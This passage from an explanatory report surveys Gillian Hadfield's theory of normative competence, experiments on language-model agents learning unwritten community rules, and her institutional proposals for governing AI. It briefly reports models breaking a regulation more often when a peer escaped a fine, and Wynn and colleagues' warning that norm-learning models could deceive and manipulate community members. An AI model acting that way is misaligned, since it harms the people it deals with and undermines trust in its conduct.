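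Their test used a simulated farming village, with agents run on the language model GPT-4. Chieftains announced which fruit everyone should pick, and villagers could criticise one another's choices. The villagers followed a script, obeying either one particular chieftain or none. The newcomer's only instruction was to "be a good citizen".

For each possible choice, the module prompted the language model to predict whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise it. The module gave more weight to chieftains whose views matched the villagers' criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chieftains each start with a weight of 1, which halves with each mismatch. After three mismatches, one chieftain's weight falls to 0.125, and the module follows the other.

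When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, the newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every version of the game. Without the module, it often failed to settle on that fruit. When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, the newcomer with the module learned to ignore him too if there were enough villagers. It often obeyed him when there was one villager, but almost never when there were five.

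Hadfield and Weingast propose that people coordinate through a shared classification institution. The experiment shows that a language model can identify one when the designers have built in the idea of looking for it. Sarkar and colleagues ran each version only three times. They claim that the module raises the group's welfare, but the game had no harvest payoffs. The agents were told only that the village did better if everyone picked the same crop.

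### Inferring a norm from silence

The most direct test of normative competence also removes the chieftains. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built a small community of language models that shares its reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm. Hadfield is the senior author.

The community's two established members run on GPT-5 nano, and the newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. All three answer expert-level multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro collection and revise their answers over three rounds of debate. If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the others reply only "No response." The newcomer usually answers better after reading their reasoning, so it has something to gain from learning the norm. Over 50 questions, it goes from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

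Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms. They adapted 38 from the kind of instructions in a standard instruction-following test, such as including a musical note or writing fewer than 30 words. The other ten use made-up words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". The norms are deliberately silly rules, because a model that already knew a community's norms from its training data would not need to learn them.

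A newcomer that could remember only its last ten debates never exceeded 0.3 accuracy on the questions, and never approached the accuracy it achieved when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even a version run on Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, largely failed to follow the norms. Wynn and colleagues then added four kinds of normative module, each of which rewrote the newcomer's draft before the others saw it.

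| Module | What it learns from | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Members' conversations | Rewrites the draft to match their style, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Members' conversations | States the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Members' conversations and newcomer messages that met with refusal | Looks for the difference between them, then states and applies a rule |
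| Theory of Mind | Members' and newcomer's messages | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then combines the estimates into a rule |

The modules helped, but unevenly. With Gemma 4 31B running the module, newcomers followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for two smaller models. The success rate was 61% for norms that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol, and 17% for norms that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice. One combination of model and module learned to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time, although the rules differ only in the nonsense word. This gap makes it doubtful that the module had a general method for inferring rules.

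Direct Edit did best, averaging 61%, even though it never analyzes refusals. This result fits poorly with the idea that agents learn norms by attending to sanctions, but the comparison was uneven because two other modules had instructions that conflicted with some of the norms. The Contrastive module's instructions forbade special characters, though about a third of the norms required a symbol or emoji. The Theory of Mind module was instructed to ignore length, though some norms were only about length. Having the Theory of Mind module also estimate how members saw the newcomer raised its score on six norms only slightly, from 20.0% to 21.1%.

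### Copying habits along with rules

Imitation works as long as everything the members do in common is a norm, so Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member also liked to add stars. Wynn and colleagues measured over-imitation, the psychologists' term for copying actions that serve no purpose, by how often the newcomer copied any of these habits.

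Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more habits. Many combinations of model and module copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The two modules that compared members' messages with the newcomer's copied somewhat less, but they still made mistakes. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but added a star and the words "side" and "velmish", and invented a purpose for each. In another, the Contrastive module missed the required star and named "velmish" as the rule.

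Wynn and colleagues next limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying the habits left fewer words for everything else. A newcomer that understood the norm would drop the sonnet and keep the symbol. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50%. In earlier psychological experiments, by contrast, preschool children copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside.

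Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without identifying which parts the community enforces. Some of this follows from the design of Direct Edit and Infer + Edit, which learn only from members' conversations. Direct Edit is also explicitly instructed to match the patterns it finds there. The Theory of Mind module also received the newcomer's messages, but members' messages came without the speakers' names, which made it harder to detect that a habit belonged to one member. The evidence from the word limit is also indirect, because a sonnet in every example might distract a model from the symbol.

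*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second study from Hadfield's group, found less over-imitation. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model from OpenAI, on eight norms the model had already learned perfectly, but with a pointless habit added to everyone else in the simulated community. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, and in one of them it took people's pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing. The test was easier because the model had already mastered the norms, but the result suggests that over-imitation depends on the model and the setting.

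### Learning from what happens to others

NormGym puts a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café, where it has to take a seat or order and then leave. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps the newcomer is on its own, and it succeeds only if it completes its task without breaking the norm.

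Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four smaller models scored between 0 and 3.3%. The tasks were easy apart from the norms, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them when violations were ignored. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm. This supports letting systems look up written rules where they exist.

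People can solve these tasks, but the study does not show how much better they are than the models. Li and colleagues recruited 50 participants but reported only the best result for each norm. These best results averaged 88%.

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once held on to a false rule about keeping a distance from members of other groups while it watched 173 moves that broke the rule go unpunished. It dropped the rule only after it received a penalty itself. This matters for Hadfield's theory, in which everyone who sees third-party punishment learns from it, and for settings such as hospitals, where an agent that had to break each norm once to learn it would be a poor fit.

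The models also invented rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the true norm. Training helped only a little. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others, its success rate rose from zero to 13.7%, or about seven of 51 tests, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

AI models respond to a peer's punishment when the rule is already clear. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports how often models complied with a regulation after learning what had happened to a peer. When no fine was threatened, Llama 4 Maverick complied 96% of the time when told nothing about a peer, 100% when told a peer had paid a fine, and 58% when told a peer had escaped one. Each figure comes from about 25 runs. These results agree with Hadfield and Weingast's theory that compliance depends on seeing others enforce the rules.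 Another result fits the theory less well. When Llama was told nothing about a peer, the threat of a small fine lowered its compliance from 96% to 68%, perhaps because the fine looked like a price for breaking the rule.

Models also have to recognise sanctions in real communities, which do not use red crosses. *SCENE* (2026) tested six models in simulated group chats and measured how often they corrected their behaviour after others objected. They did so 80.4% of the time after a direct complaint but only 61.4% after mockery.

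### What success at these tests would mean

Arbitrary norms make for a clean test of learning, but nobody can guess why a message needs a musical note. Models might do better with real norms that have a purpose, just as a care worker can often guess why a corridor has to stay clear. They might also do worse, because real norms change, overlap and conflict, and people enforce them inconsistently. Each NormGym community had one fixed norm and punished every violation immediately.

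The newcomer in *Reading the Room* was a small model, although larger models ran its modules. NormGym used far stronger models and still found a large gap, so size alone does not explain the failures, though later models may score higher.

Neither of the two 2026 studies from Hadfield's group tested whether a newcomer would help enforce a norm, which is part of what she means by normative competence. NormGym's newcomer can only move or wait. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another and get a violator banned, but their instructions make reporting every agent's responsibility. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents would take on the burden of enforcement without being told to.

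A perfect score would not show that an agent behaves well. A missing musical note harms nobody, so agents in these tests never have to choose between fitting in and doing right. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on old material, such as children's stories from 20 years ago, may perpetuate outdated norms. Learning from a community's current reactions, as Hadfield recommends, would reduce that risk but would not help where the current norms are cruel. Wynn and colleagues add that models able to learn any group's unspoken conventions could use them to deceive and manipulate its members.

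## Citations, people and the Johns Hopkins programme

Hadfield's research group ran the most direct tests of her theory, and people who have studied or published with her wrote much of the other recent work that draws on it. These papers show that the theory is in use, but they are weaker evidence that it has persuaded researchers with no connection to her.

### How other researchers use her work

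In her CV, Hadfield lists nine talks on the 2018 paper she wrote with Hadfield-Menell, given between December 2017 and January 2019 to economists, lawyers and computer scientists. Paolo Bova led a two-hour seminar on the paper at Cambridge University's engineering department in November 2018.

Later works that cite Hadfield rely on her to very different degrees, which a citation count would not show. Kolt mentions her work only in passing in *Superintelligence and Law*. Nay borrowed more in 2022, taking the comparison between contracts and rewards but not the remedy. Leibo and colleagues reject Hadfield and Weingast's model in a 2026 discussion. *Reading the Room* and NormGym are based on her theory, which their experiments test, but both came from her own group.

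*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), is harder to place. They argue that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's, so AI systems and institutions have to be aligned together. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform, then advertising figures, then quarterly revenue, and loses its meaning along the way. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why people hold a value as well as what they choose. They would apply these models in five areas, including "normatively competent agents".

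Edelman and colleagues use Hadfield's phrase, but their theory differs from hers. In her model, an agent needs to know which acts a group will punish, and the group's reasons matter only because they help predict this. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to reason from the justifications themselves. They also think social pressure can distort a person's real values, so a career chosen to please others should not count as evidence of what someone cares about. In Hadfield's model, the prospect of other people's disapproval holds norms in place.

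The paper is also less independent of Hadfield than its long author list suggests. Six of its 32 authors have published with her, including Andrew Koh and Atrisha Sarkar. Sarkar, a core contributor to the paper, is a former postdoctoral fellow of Hadfield's and had already co-written *Normative Modules* with her, so the shared phrase is probably not a coincidence.

### Students and collaborators

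Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield's son, has been her most regular co-author on AI, and her CV lists six joint publications since 2019. He has also developed the contract side of the argument without her, in work on formal contracts between learning agents and in a 2020 paper with Simon Zhuang. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a system pursuing an incomplete objective can divert resources from the things the objective omits to the things it measures, much as a teacher might give up creative work for test preparation. Papers like these extend the approach, but they are not evidence that outsiders have taken it up.

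Rakshit Trivedi, the third author of the Knight essay, works on institutions for simulated agents. In 2024, he and Hadfield presented a workshop paper on the subject with Hadfield-Menell, Sarkar, Leibo and others. A further project is in progress.

Hadfield's CV shows that Noam Kolt is her former doctoral student in law and that they have written at least five papers together, including the legal alignment survey. Kolt almost certainly knew her work when he wrote *Governing AI Agents*, but the article's argument rests on agency law, and his training with her does not make that argument hers. Hadfield has since cited the article, so ideas have moved in both directions. Cullen O'Keefe, the main proponent of law-following AI, has co-written three papers with her.

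Most of the current researchers belong to the Normativity Lab, which she leads at Johns Hopkins.

| Researcher | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinos Mitsopoulos | Research scientist | How agents recognise, learn and adapt to social norms |
| Harsh Satija | Postdoctoral fellow | How people can oversee AI agents that are better informed or more persuasive than they are |
| Maria Ryskina | Postdoctoral fellow | Training language models to follow norms of argument, so that non-experts can trust their reasoning |
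| Rebekah Gelpí | Postdoctoral researcher | How norms and culture emerge in groups of people or AI systems |
| Andrea Wynn | Doctoral student | Making AI more reliable with ideas from the cognitive and social sciences |
| Binze Li | Doctoral student | How AI agents learn unwritten rules in shared environments |
| Kuleen Sasse | Doctoral student | How AI and institutions such as legal systems affect one another |
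| Shuhui Zhu | Doctoral student | How to get agents with partly conflicting interests to cooperate |

Of the lab's twelve scientists, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, only Alexander Bernier, a visiting student, lists a law degree. None lists contract theory as a subject, although Zhu's work on incentives draws on economics. The younger researchers have mostly taken up Hadfield's theory of norms, which they can turn into experiments, and use the comparison with contracts to motivate those experiments.

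As part of the programme, Hadfield also works with the anthropologist Sarah Mathew to study how the Turkana of Kenya keep and change their rules without a central authority. They share a $2.2 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, running from 2026 to 2029, for research on how moral communities expand.

### The chair and a neighbouring lab

Hadfield announced on June 3, 2024 that she would join Johns Hopkins University on July 1, in its new School of Government and Policy and its engineering school (*Hadfield joining Johns Hopkins University*, 2024). The university's June 2025 job advertisement, *AI Policy Researcher*, gives her title as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance and describes her as having "recently joined", which may be why some accounts date the move to 2025. In the autumn of 2025 she taught engineering students a course on AI safety, alignment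 and governance.

A second group at Johns Hopkins, the MINT Research Lab founded by the philosopher Seth Lazar, devotes 70% of its programme to normative competence. Its outline of the programme does not mention Hadfield, although Lazar has co-written papers with her and commented on drafts of the Knight essay. Moral philosophers have long used "normative competence" for the ability to recognise and respond to moral reasons, which a person needs in order to be responsible for what she does, and the lab uses the term in a similar sense.

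Its researchers test whether a model identifies what matters morally in a situation, ties its reasons to those features, uses those reasons to reach a verdict, and judges similar cases alike. They don't grade the verdict, because reasonable people disagree about verdicts. Hadfield's tests do grade the outcome, since an agent either follows the community's norm or breaks it. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might explain exactly why a salesman's racist email is wrong but misjudge whether the local business community would stop dealing with his firm.

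### An AI agent that chooses suppliers

That salesman comes from an essay Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the fullest statement of her current agenda. They imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer, perhaps from thousands of firms and for hundreds of products. The retailer tells it to consider price, quality and reliability, and cannot practically check every decision. The agent then faces situations its instructions do not cover. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. People on social media accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes. A supplier that has delivered late offers to make up for it by sending money to the agent's crypto wallet, or by filing a false safety complaint against the retailer's competitor.

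Some of these are easy, but communities could reasonably differ over the offensive email. One community might expect the retailer to drop a supplier whose salesman insults a racial group but ignore his insults to a political party. Another might hold that a salesman's opinions have no bearing on a purchase, and a third might refuse to deal with anyone who brings personal attacks into business. The agent has to find out which view its community holds.

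Hadfield and colleagues break this ability into parts that engineers could work on separately. The agent must notice sanctions, including subtle ones such as a fall in orders, and trace them to the action that caused them. It must predict how people would judge something it has not yet done. It should learn what sanctions have in common across communities, so that it doesn't have to start over in each one, and know whom to ask when it is unsure. It must tell its owner how much disapproval a choice is likely to bring, and distinguish an owner who means to challenge a norm from an agent that has misunderstood one.

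Hadfield and colleagues measure an agent's competence by comparing it with an agent that already knows the local norms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the informed agent would earn the retailer 100 and the newcomer earns 94. The shortfall is 6, and a competent agent keeps it small in all the communities it might enter. Some loss is unavoidable if an agent can learn certain rules only by breaking them. An agent that must learn three such rules, at a penalty of 2 each, loses at least 6. They expect agents to avoid most of this loss because human communities share many rules and have institutions that explain them. The NormGym results are discouraging, since the models learned mostly from their own violations.

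### Institutions that machines can consult

The proposal therefore combines better agents with digital classification institutions, which would tell agents what a community counts as punishable. Some of these institutions could grow out of existing systems. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, could also vouch that an agent has passed tests of its behaviour, and withdraw the certificate if it misbehaves. Ratings like those on online marketplaces could record how an agent has treated its partners. Platforms already check images against a shared list of digital fingerprints of child abuse material, and an AI tutor could use a similar list to check which teaching materials parents and teachers have approved.

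None of these can settle a new kind of case, so Hadfield and colleagues propose a new body, the Model Specification Institution. Its members might form a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury. Democratic rules govern who sits on it, much as the law governs the choice of jurors, and AI companies have no say. The members deliberate and write a document that sets out the standards. The institution then produces worked examples of acts that meet or break those standards, and a reward model, a program that scores an agent's behaviour against them. Developers can train agents on these materials, and an agent can consult the document as it reasons. If a case remains unclear, the agent sends a question while it is working and receives a ruling, either from a human jury or from a program that predicts what the jury would decide. Real juries continue to decide some cases to keep the predictions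 accurate.

In the supplier example, a retailers' association could set up such an institution and adopt a general standard against yielding to political pressure. That standard would be enough for the agent to reject the official's request about the supplier who opposed him. If the official instead complains of unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether a court has found any, or whether the labour rules are in dispute. If he complains that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, the standard against political pressure may conflict with a standard of civility, and the agent would have to ask for a ruling. Retailers could choose whether to join. For matters that a community does not leave to choice, such as bribes and false reports to regulators, legislators could require agents to obey the law, and the state could run an institution that tells them how the law applies.

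Hadfield's theory does not explain how a new classification institution gains authority. Anyone can publish standards that nobody else follows. The essay suggests that retailers may join a voluntary body because customers value membership, or because it saves them the work of supervising their agents. These motives could also lead them to choose the least demanding body. For a trade association, competition law also limits how far rival firms may agree on whom to buy from. If there are several institutions, an agent may receive contradictory rulings. The theory requires a single shared classification, so some higher body would have to decide which ruling prevails, as courts do when a church's rules conflict with national law.

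### Registries and regulatory markets

Hadfield's proposals for governing AI companies follow the same pattern of building institutions before writing detailed rules. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) brings three of them together. The first, which she made in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, is a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so the government could quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Suspension would do less about copies that people had already downloaded. The second proposal is a register that links each AI agent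 to a responsible person or company, so that anyone who wants to sue over a contract the agent signed knows whom to sue. If legislators ever let agents own property and be sued themselves, the register would also record their assets.

The third proposal is the regulatory market, which Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments lack the knowledge to write technical rules for AI, and industry has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under the proposal, the government sets only the result it wants, for example that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out technical requirements and compete for AI companies as clients. Every company must hire one. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator whose clients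 miss the target loses its licence and therefore all its business. This is convincing for car accidents, which soon show up in statistics. The reply is weaker for her other example, that a model should not make it easier to build a biological weapon, because a lax regulator might go undetected until a disaster. Credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the firms whose bonds they rate, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

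Legislators have considered a related idea, in which private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations, check AI systems under government supervision. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve these bodies and that developers they certified gain a defence in injury lawsuits. Certification under the bill was voluntary, whereas a regulatory market requires every company to take part. Hadfield's CV lists her as a senior adviser since 2025 to Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, and as a speaker on a panel for the Ohio House's technology committee in March 2026. These roles gave her opportunities to influence such plans, but they do not show that legislators took the idea from her. Private certification under public supervision is much older than her proposal, and Hadfield points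 to the American securities industry, where a private body supervised by a government agency has long regulated brokers.
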